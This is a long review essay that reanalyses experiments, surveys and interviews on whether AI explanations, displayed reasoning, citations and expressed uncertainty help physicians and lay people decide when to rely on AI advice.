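Between April and September 2022, an experiment with 220 American physicians compared two ways of explaining advice about chest X-rays. The group included 132 radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Some physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw the X-ray next to a typical example of the same diagnosis.

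Each physician read eight films with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Radiologists wrote the advice and prepared the explanations to imitate a good AI system, so the experiment shows how people respond to well-made explanations, but not how faithful the explanations from real AI systems are.

| Physicians' diagnostic accuracy | Box | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
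| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly helped more than examples when the advice was right. When it was wrong, both groups did badly. The small difference between them was not significant, but the experiment had too few cases with wrong advice to rule out a real difference. Weighting the two rows by the six cases with right advice and the two with wrong advice gives an overall accuracy of 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with examples. A physician who accepted all the advice without looking at the films would have scored 75%.

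The researchers also measured how quickly physicians went along with the advice, which they called "simple trust". Physicians who saw boxes did so faster than those who saw examples, whether the advice was right or wrong. They spent about 19 seconds on the advice, compared with about 23. This suggests that the boxes worked at least partly by making people accept advice sooner. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how useful the physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses, so they did not seem to notice the effect.

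When the advice was right, boxes helped radiologists only if the system reported low confidence, and helped the other physicians only if it reported high confidence. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists were especially swayed by boxes when reported confidence was high, while radiologists were especially sceptical of examples when it was low.

Since nobody in this experiment received advice without an explanation, it cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

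### Neurosurgeons with and without heat maps

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues did include that comparison in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents, to distinguish glioblastomas, the highest grade of glioma, from lower-grade gliomas using MRI scans of 25 brain tumours. The AI model classified 22 of the 25 correctly. The researchers made the heat maps with SmoothGrad, the most faithful of 16 methods in their own tests.

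Each doctor first recorded a judgement alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw the heat map, and could change the judgement after each of these two steps. Average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's answer (p = 0.002) and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second gain was not significant (p = 0.35). Neither figure was significantly above the 88.0% that the AI scored alone, so the doctors and the AI did not achieve complementary performance.

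We can use the counts Jin and colleagues report to work out how the doctors performed when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| Doctors' correct decisions | Alone | With AI's answer | With answer and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (670 decisions) | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
| AI wrong (89 decisions) | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |

(These counts pool all the decisions, so they give slightly different totals from the averages across doctors.)

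The AI's answer helped the doctors in cases where it was right and misled them in some where it was wrong. They changed 44 decisions to match it, 36 of them correctly. After seeing the heat maps, they changed only 13 more, nine for the better and four for the worse. If the maps had exposed the AI's errors, accuracy in the bottom row should have risen back towards 56% or beyond, but the number of correct decisions in that row rose by only one.

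The doctors also rated how closely each map matched their own judgement, on a scale from 0 to 10. The map's average rating was 3.1 in one case where the AI was right and 4.1 in one where it was wrong. A doctor who went by the plausibility of the maps would have trusted the AI more in the case it got wrong. The researchers chose these two cases as illustrations, so they do not show how often this happens. Doctors also differed widely in their ratings of the same map.

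Doctors' average trust in the AI rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw its test results. After 25 cases with its answers and heat maps, the average was almost unchanged at 6.6, but opinions had spread out, with some doctors trusting the AI more than before and others less. When asked what they would use heat maps for, 18 doctors chose building and calibrating their trust, the most common choice.

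The design may understate how much heat maps can help, because each doctor had already committed to an answer twice before seeing one. But the clinicians in the Michigan experiment saw the heat maps together with the model's ratings, and the maps did not undo the damage from wrong advice there either.

### Experiments with lay people

Several early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight of them and found that in each, the AI alone was more accurate than the people using it. In one, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. The participants improved by moving closer to the AI's answers, and they would have done better still by copying every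 one.

Bansal and colleagues, who included LIME's developer Marco Tulio Ribeiro, therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their study had 1,626 participants and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer. Some also saw its confidence, and others saw its confidence and an explanation, either highlighted words or a written argument.

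People working with the AI did better than either the AI or people working alone in every condition. But those who saw explanations did not do significantly better than those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. This is a demanding comparison, since people may already be able to use a confidence figure to judge which answers to doubt. These explanations added little to that figure, which is easier to produce.

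A pilot study with beer reviews suggests how explanations misled people. When the software highlighted only the words that supported the AI's answer, a reader could see a highlighted, cheerful opening sentence and miss the complaint at the end. People followed wrong advice less often when the software also highlighted words that counted against the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues then tried highlighting both kinds of words only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy.

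More recently, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found a similar pattern with an early version of GPT-4. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI was wrong on four of every 20 cases. On those four, lay people gave the wrong answer 54% of the time without AI, 76% with the AI's answer alone and 80% when it came with written reasoning. For tutors, the figures were 52%, 66% and 75%. Across both groups, written reasoning significantly increased overreliance, but highlighting did not. Neither significantly changed overall accuracy.

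The tutors and the lay people were both right about 70% of the time without AI. When they had the AI's advice, the tutors did slightly worse than the lay people overall, because they overruled more of its right answers. Experts therefore do not necessarily use advice better than lay people, at least when they are no more accurate on their own.

Other experiments have measured trust instead of decisions. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested whether an explanation needs content to produce trust. They drew on a finding from social psychology that people are more willing to grant a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food and gave no explanations, real explanations or "placebic" ones that conveyed no information. Placebic explanations produced about as much stated trust as real ones. Each group had about ten people, too few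 to reliably detect a moderate difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence that empty explanations can raise trust than that content makes no difference.

Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust in AI*, asked 80 students to play patients with stomach trouble over six simulated weeks. A mock diagnostic system first told them they had irritable bowel syndrome and later changed its diagnosis to coeliac disease. Students who saw a chart of the likely diagnoses and a written reason each week were more satisfied around the time of the change. A tutorial at the start warned that the system begins with the most likely diagnosis and can be wrong. It improved students' understanding of how the system worked but did not make them more satisfied.

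All the students received the same diagnoses in the same order, so the system's performance cannot explain the differences in satisfaction. Satisfaction may still matter, since a patient who understands why her diagnosis has changed might be more likely to come back.

### Pooled results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

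g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

with a small correction for sample size. A g of 0.5 means that the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

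Neither showing the AI's explanation nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to either comparison. Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46, interval 0.28 to 0.66), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54, interval −0.71 to −0.37).

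Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people did two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement. If so, people's own knowledge may matter more for appropriate reliance than anything the interface shows them.

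Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. The evidence for that advice is weaker than one would expect from the number of experiments. Results varied greatly between experiments, so an average effect near zero could hide explanations that help in some tasks and harm in others. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on other features, such as the kind of AI, but had too few studies to test this. They also pooled measures of performance, which can hide a rise in overreliance.

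*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) is a newer review of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Heat maps and other attributions were more often associated with better opinions of the AI, while their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases or medical concepts were associated with both better opinions and better decisions. The reviewers did not pool the results into a single effect, and they describe the research as "methodologically fragile". They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias.

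In the chest X-ray experiment, boxes worked better than typical examples whenever the advice was right, which is in some tension with the findings on similar cases. The results could both hold, because a box can show a physician where to look for a small abnormality and a similar case can show her what a rare disease looks like. There is still too little good evidence to say which kind of explanation suits which task.

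### When an explanation makes an answer cheaper to check

The most promising account of when explanations do help starts from the effort of checking. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people who follow wrong advice are often making a reasonable choice to save effort. We can write a simple version of the choice as follows. A person should check an answer if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the cost of acting on a wrong answer and c is the cost of checking. (This leaves out the risk of overruling a right answer by mistake.)

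Suppose a worker loses 10 cents for each wrong answer, the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and checking catches 90% of its errors. Checking an answer is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 cents on average. If she values the effort of checking at 3 cents, she does better by accepting every answer. An explanation that reduces this to 1 cent makes checking worthwhile, and she will start to catch errors.

The same formula shows how an explanation can do harm. If it convinces her that the AI is wrong only 10% of the time, checking seems worth 0.9 cents, and she will not check even if it costs only 1 cent.

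Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They varied the difficulty of the mazes and the explanations, and how much people earned, and found that all of these affected overreliance. Explanations reduced overreliance in some conditions. Mazes suit this test well because tracing a proposed route through a hard maze to see whether it crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze.

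Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the experiments with beer reviews, argued that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations do not. A person can verify a route through a maze by following it to the exit, but a heat map over a lung does not help a doctor verify that the shadow there is pneumonia.

This account helps explain several of the results above. In the Michigan experiment, a clinician who noticed that the model had responded to bone density learned that the model's reason was bad, but she still had to diagnose the patient herself. The highlights in the beer reviews let people read less, but people sometimes skipped text they needed to check the AI's answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people spent about 6 seconds on a case with the AI's answer alone and 10 to 13 seconds when it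 came with an explanation, but the explanations did not make them significantly more accurate.

One film in the chest X-ray experiment may show that the account holds in medicine. The patient had a broken rib, which is easy to overlook until someone points it out. When the advice was right, 64% of physicians who saw a box got the diagnosis right, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical example. When the advice wrongly reported a nodule on the same film, six of 27 physicians with a box and two of 31 with an example still gave the right diagnosis. Perhaps the box let some of them see that there was no nodule inside it. But these numbers are very small, and on another film with wrong advice, physicians with examples did better than those with boxes.

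The account would be true by definition if an explanation counted as easy to check whenever it helped. The maze experiments avoid this problem because the researchers set the difficulty in advance. None of the medical experiments described here did this, so in medicine the account fits the failures better than it predicts successes. A fair test would first measure how long doctors take to verify an answer with and without each kind of explanation, then see whether the explanations that save the most time also reduce overreliance.

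A promising medical explanation would let a doctor check the answer herself. Suppose a system reports that a patient's heart is enlarged and draws the lines it measured across the heart and the chest. The doctor can see whether the lines are in the right places and work out the ratio. Like the nurse who can recalculate a dose of paracetamol, she does not need the explanation to be faithful. But this kind of explanation is only possible when the answer depends on something a person can verify quickly.

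### What short experiments leave out

The neurosurgeons saw three wrong outputs each in a survey that took 30 to 40 minutes, and the clinicians in Michigan's experiment saw six cases with AI. Neither group had much chance to learn how useful the heat maps were. In the earlier calculation, a weak map convinces a doctor on 85% of wrong outputs and a strong map on 30%. To tell which kind she has, a doctor needs to see perhaps ten wrong outputs and find out that they were wrong. If a system errs in 2% of cases, that takes about 500 cases, or six months at 20 cases a week.

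With months of practice and feedback, doctors might learn to recognise the heat maps that tend to accompany AI errors. They might equally stop looking at the maps, as *Attitudinal Tensions* predicts people will after accepting hundreds of good recommendations in a row. Even in the short survey, 23 of the 35 neurosurgeons wanted to see the heat map in fewer than 30% of cases, although they were more likely to want it when they disagreed with the AI. Experimenters usually include many more errors than a hospital would tolerate, so they may overestimate how alert people stay.

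Participants also usually work alone. A hospital doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can ask a radiologist, order another scan or wait a day to see how the patient does. She may hear from a colleague that the system often mistakes one condition for another. An explanation might be more useful in such a conversation than to one person at a screen, because it gives colleagues something specific to argue about. But colleagues can also persuade each other to trust a bad system, and an experiment on individuals would not reveal either effect.

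A wrong answer in an online survey hurts nobody, and the physicians in the chest X-ray experiment received a $10 gift card whatever they decided. A doctor who may have to explain a death to a family has more reason to check, so L in the formula is much larger. But in a crowded emergency department, each minute of checking is harder to spare. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

Some researchers have tried to make the setting more realistic. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians examined a mannequin in a simulated intensive care unit and reviewed the patient's data before an experimenter playing the nurse asked what to prescribe. The AI's recommendations were sometimes unsafe. The simulation adds some of the pressure of a real ward, but each physician saw only six patients, and mistakes could not harm a real person.

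A hospital could study all of this at once by switching its heat maps on and off at random for different doctors over a year and counting the errors that later tests reveal. The study would need many thousands of patients, because a good system is rarely wrong and an explanation can prevent harm only when the output is wrong.

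## Experiments on reasoning, citations and confidence shown by chat assistants

People who use chat assistants see explanations every day, in fluent text that the model giving the answer has often written. Heat maps come from a separate program, and few people outside research and medicine see them. When a diagnosis is wrong, a heat map may expose the error by highlighting an irrelevant part of the image. A language model that recommends the wrong drug can still write sensibly about the patient's symptoms, the dose and the side effects, so readers may learn little from its sensible tone about whether the recommendation is right.

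Besides displaying its reasoning, a chat assistant may give a written rationale that follows the answer and argues for it, cite sources, and express uncertainty, with anything from "I'm not sure" to a percentage. According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the model's reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. In a survey of nine experienced users for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight said they reviewed a model's reasoning sometimes or often.

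### Judging answers to hard problems

Palod and colleagues tested how people judge answers they cannot check. They gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had got four right and four wrong. Participants said whether they thought each answer was right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

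A group of 25 people saw only the answers. The other groups also saw R1's full reasoning, a summary of it, a rationale arguing that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer. Other language models wrote the summaries, rationales and arguments.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
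| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. This does not support their conclusion that reasoning, like one-sided rationales, persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right. The one-sided rationale did raise acceptance of both, but by only four points for wrong answers. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest (47.3%) in the group that saw no explanation.

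People accepted wrong answers least often when shown arguments for and against. This is encouraging, but each percentage in the table rests on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance, and all the differences for wrong answers are well below that. The increases in accepting right answers with full reasoning and with the one-sided rationale are close to 14 points.

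Participants' sense of whether an explanation had helped was a poor guide. They said the one-sided rationale helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written the rationale afterwards, without access to how R1 reached its answer. The published percentages imply that people found the rationale helpful for about 84% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones, so finding it helpful was almost no indication that an answer was right. For the full reasoning, the figures were about 62% and 51%, which makes it a better indicator but still a weak one. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, although only about 55% of those answers were right.

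### Following more advice without catching more errors

A larger experiment gives clearer evidence on written rationales. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs of each car, its specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, which was right in 75% of cases by design. Half of the participants also saw written rationales for the advice.

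The rationales raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points among participants who saw only the overall advice. The gain was 3.8 points among those who also saw two separate verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. Mishra and colleagues call this an increase in appropriate reliance.

Participants shown rationales did better because they agreed with the AI more often, as in the experiments with fake hotel reviews. They followed right advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without rationales. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could well be chance. Because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, the overall gain was 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 2.9 percentage points. The most accurate group got 66.9% of its decisions right, while someone who accepted all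 the advice without looking at the cars would have got 75% right.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the rationales described how the system reached its advice but added no evidence about the car. A buyer who reads that the mileage is low for the car's age can already see the mileage and the age. She may feel she understands the advice better but be no better able to judge whether the price is fair.

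More worryingly, people relied more on the advice when they saw the two separate verdicts agree, even though agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. The researchers had selected the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether the verdicts agreed or not. Seeing the verdicts agree raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the rate at which they overruled wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Seeing them disagree made no difference. People seem to have treated the verdicts as independent opinions, although both came from the same model, which can make the same mistake twice. Someone who asks a chat assistant the same question again and gets the same answer should be cautious for the same reason.

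### When people know something the AI does not

A doctor who consults a chat assistant usually has information that the assistant lacks, such as how ill the patient looks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether displaying an AI's reasoning distracts people from such information. In the experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers and received advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating of "personality fit", which mattered more to the right decision than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating.

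Participants made their own decision on each candidate before seeing the advice, and then made a final decision. They earned money for each correct decision. Some saw no reasoning, some saw one paragraph of reasoning, and some saw three separate lines of reasoning for the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
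| Agreement with AI, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People appropriately relied on the AI less when an extra rating gave them information it lacked. But people who had seen the AI's reasoning reduced their reliance less, and the extra rating improved their accuracy less. The length of the reasoning did not significantly affect their agreement with the AI.

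Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. But part of the smaller gain may have arisen because people with reasoning started from a higher score and had less to gain. The researchers report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy on the first 20 candidates, when the AI was the better judge and so agreeing with it helped. The figures for the gain therefore don't show by themselves how much worse people with reasoning did on the last 20. The rise in agreement on those 20 is better evidence of harm, because the task was set up so that a person with the extra rating was more accurate than the AI.

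The text in this experiment also differed from the reasoning that R1 produced for the science problems. For the extensive version, the researchers had a language model write three reasons for the final decision, phrased as if the model were still deciding. Readers therefore saw only reasons for that decision. Raw reasoning often includes doubts and abandoned attempts, which might give a careful reader more reason to hesitate.

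### Noticing flaws in the reasoning

Displayed reasoning can help people catch errors only if they notice the flaws in it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture and an AI system's verdict and reasoning on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, then how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

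| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people spotted contradictions and invented material, but about 60% missed it when a step was absent. A missing step may be harder to notice because readers have to work out what the argument needs, while a contradiction is visible on the page. Some readers may also have filled in the step themselves and thought it too obvious to mention, which would not be a mistake.

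People who reported an error in flawed reasoning gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 among those who missed it, which is close to the rating for sound reasoning. Readers therefore seem to respond sensibly to the flaws they notice, with misplaced trust coming from those they miss. Park and colleagues also examined reasoning from six AI models and found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of it, making the flaw that people were worst at noticing also the most common. GPT-5.2 did most of this checking, and two people reviewed a sample.

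The experiment probably overestimates how many flaws people notice in daily use, because it asked them directly whether there was an error, which a chat assistant does not do. Another AI model could do the checking, but the six models had the same weakness as people and found 30% to 68% of the missing steps. A model told to look specifically for missing steps found 90% of them but also wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

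Park and colleagues also rewrote the reasoning to sound hedged, with words such as "might" and "perhaps", or confident, with words such as "definitely" and "clear". People reported errors in 50.4% of cases with hedged reasoning, 47.0% with neutral reasoning and 40.5% with confident reasoning, but their agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include cases with sound reasoning, since they are well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flaw. Some of the drop may therefore be due to fewer false alarms. Even so, a confident tone is not evidence that reasoning is sound, and people who treat it as evidence will miss errors.

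### Citations

Unlike a rationale, a citation gives people a way to check the answer against a source outside the model. It may also reassure people who never look at the source. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 303 people, who each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the software ran each answer through a search engine and cited the top results. For others, it cited random pages from searches for earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about mortgages.

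People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The software looked for the pages for the relevant citations only after GPT-4 had written its answer, so the answer was not based on them.

People checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. Checking meant holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so even fewer people may have read a source. Answers whose random citations were checked received an average trust rating of 7.55, about the same as answers without citations (7.73). Seeing the addresses may have removed the reassurance that the citations gave, or people who were already suspicious may have been the ones who checked. The results don't show which explanation is right.

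Ding and colleagues measured trust but not whether people caught wrong answers. Sunnie Kim and colleagues studied reliance directly in 2025. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of that study, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. The two experiments are compatible because people can be reassured by a citation they don't open, but become wary if they read the source and find that it contradicts the answer.

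A bad citation can be a useful warning. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave people medical answers from GPT-4o-mini with links. Some participants found broken or irrelevant links and took them as a sign that the model had made things up. This warning is useful only if such links are more common in wrong answers than in right ones, and only to people who click.

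### Expressed uncertainty

An assistant can also tell people how far to trust an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues found that the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. An impersonal statement that there was uncertainty was less effective, so the wording matters even when the doubt expressed is the same.

Villavicencio and colleagues compared more detailed displays of uncertainty. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, along with answers, half of which were correct. Everyone could open the links or search the web before answering. One group saw no display of uncertainty, and another saw a single bar for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning, and the fourth saw red shading on the words the model had been least likely to choose.

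The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, though one might expect a warning to lower it. The researchers estimated that agreement rose by about six points whether the AI's answer was right or wrong. One possible reason is that readers took unshaded words as confirmed. But a word's probability is a poor measure of whether a claim is true. A model may assign similar probabilities to "often" and "usually", where the choice hardly matters, and a high probability to the name of the wrong bacterium.

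The diagram did not change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without outside sources. One participant said there was no need to check because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". If that explanation is right, people replaced an independent check with the model's own confidence estimate, and language models are often overconfident about answers they get wrong.

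None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% and was highest in the group that saw no uncertainty estimates. The researchers deliberately used common methods for estimating uncertainty without selecting for good ones. This makes the experiment a fair test of what current assistants could easily show, but more accurate estimates might still help people.

### What users can do with each display

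These displays differ in how well they could help users tell right answers from wrong ones, and in whether users who doubt an answer can act on that doubt.

| Display | Possible sign of an error | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed reasoning | A contradiction, an invented fact or a wrong calculation | Repeat the steps, if she knows the subject |
| One-sided rationale | Very little, as the model argues for its answer either way | Look up the facts it mentions |
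| Arguments for and against | A serious objection | Find out whether the objection holds |
| Citation | A source that is missing or does not support the answer | Open it and read it |
| Expressed uncertainty | Low confidence, if the estimates are accurate | Check this answer before the others |

Citations look the most promising on both counts, but only for people who open them. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers with citations, and 200 of the answers are wrong. The sources support 95% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. A user who reads every source will find 140 wrong answers that lack support. If she reads the sources for only 100 answers chosen at random, she will find about 14. She will see the remaining wrong answers with reassuring citations beside them.

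Stating uncertainty has the opposite limitation. Suppose an assistant says it is 60% sure of a yes-or-no answer, and such answers are right 60% of the time. The user now knows the answer is doubtful, but unless she can find out more, accepting it is still her best choice. This may be why Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to an AI system's accuracy without improving their decisions, a result Palod and colleagues also cite.

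The two displays could work well together. If the user in the example chose her 100 answers for their low confidence, and half of them were wrong, she would find about 35 unsupported answers instead of 14 for the same amount of reading. But she might treat the confidence figure as a substitute for reading, as the participants who saw the diagram seem to have done.

Some indirect evidence suggests that being able to check an assistant's answers matters more than what the assistant shows about itself. Participants given the science problems had no outside sources, and they correctly judged between 54% and 60% of the answers from an AI that was right half the time. Participants given the medical questions had links and a search engine, and those who saw no expressions of uncertainty reached 65.7% accuracy with an AI that was also right half the time. The people and questions differed, so access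 to sources may not explain the gap. Testing this would require giving the same questions to people with and without working links, and recording which sources they read.

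## Surveys, interviews and observation of AI in use

Researchers have surveyed and interviewed professionals, and more rarely watched them work, to learn how trust in AI develops on the job rather than in short experiments. Most of this research comes from hospitals.

### What clinicians say about explanations

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of whom worked in intensive care or emergency departments. Forty-five (79%) agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, while 27 (47%) agreed that AI provides reliable insights. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important.

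Darla and colleagues take the gap between 79% and 47% as a sign that clinicians' trust depends on transparency, but the two figures measure different things. A doctor can expect to trust AI more once she understands it and still doubt that today's systems are reliable, perhaps because she has seen many errors in hospital records. The survey didn't cover whether an explanation would increase her trust more than, say, a year of good results on her own ward.

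People can also misjudge what an explanation does for them, as Palod and colleagues' participants did with one-sided rationales. The 79% is good evidence that these clinicians want explanations but weak evidence that explanations would help them decide when to trust a system. Of the 57 clinicians, 35 had never used AI in clinical practice. The researchers also could not tell how many people saw the invitation, so the sample may overrepresent clinicians interested in AI.

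The clinicians' trust depended heavily on how ill the patient was. For a stable patient on an ordinary ward, 43 (75%) said they would trust AI recommendations. This fell to 27 (47%) if the patient was getting worse, and 25 (44%) if the patient was critically ill in intensive care. A mistake does more harm when the patient is critically ill, so a doctor may reasonably want more evidence before depending on the same system, even without expecting it to be less accurate for sicker patients.

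Five clinicians who talked through a sepsis case were sceptical of AI for routine first steps, such as choosing the initial fluids, and more open to it for harder decisions later, such as choosing a drug to raise blood pressure. They may have seen little use for advice on steps they already knew well. If so, clinicians may most want help with the kind of patient for whom they are least willing to trust AI, although five people are too few to establish this.

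Darla and colleagues showed 11 clinicians mock-up alerts that suggested giving a patient a different intravenous fluid. Seven preferred a version with a fuller explanation and a link to the study behind the advice. Such a link gives clinicians evidence of how patients fared, as a track record would, but little information about how the model assessed this particular patient. People who ask for "explanations" may therefore partly be asking for proof that the system works.

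Eight of the 11 participants preferred an alert that did not mention AI, and some said they were tired of the term. Removing the mention of AI might make clinicians more willing to follow the advice, but it would also hide something they need to know to judge that advice. The alerts in each pair differed in several ways, so the researchers could not tell which difference explained the preferences.

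### Preferred explanations and familiar reasoning

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) asked 15 German cardiovascular professionals to compare three explanations of the same prediction about a patient with heart failure. Most preferred SHAP because its chart was easy to read. They valued counterfactuals for suggesting what to do, though these need careful interpretation before anyone bases treatment on them. They found anchors, which give a rule for the prediction, too superficial.

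These preferences are a poor guide to how much each method reveals about a model, since anchors without exceptions can be informative in cases where Günther and colleagues proved SHAP is not. A clear chart may still be the better choice for a busy doctor, provided somebody has checked that she can learn something about the model from it.

Five psychologists at a Danish online clinic gave explanations more credit. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) watched and interviewed them as they tried a tool on invented patients. The tool predicts whether a patient needs treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. It shows how uncertain each prediction is and which questionnaire scores count for and against it.

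The psychologists said that these displays resembled clinical reasoning, which helped them trust the tool. They would rely on it for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, if there were safeguards for patients at risk of suicide. Even with the explanations, they wanted continuing data on how well the tool performed.

The tool's reasoning looked familiar because its developers designed it to combine questionnaire answers into scores much as psychologists do. This design probably also makes its explanations closer to what it computes than typical post hoc explanations are. But the developers trained it on treatments that the clinic's psychologists had chosen, so its agreement with a psychologist may show that it has learned the clinic's habits, but not that the treatments work. The interviewers also asked directly about explanations and uncertainty, which made participants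 likely to describe both as important.

### Trust that clinicians expect to earn through use

In other interviews, clinicians put more weight on experience. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Eleven of the 14 linked trust to repeated use, consistent performance and seeing what happened to patients afterwards. One doctor said they would trust a system more quickly if it had always outperformed clinicians at a similar hospital.

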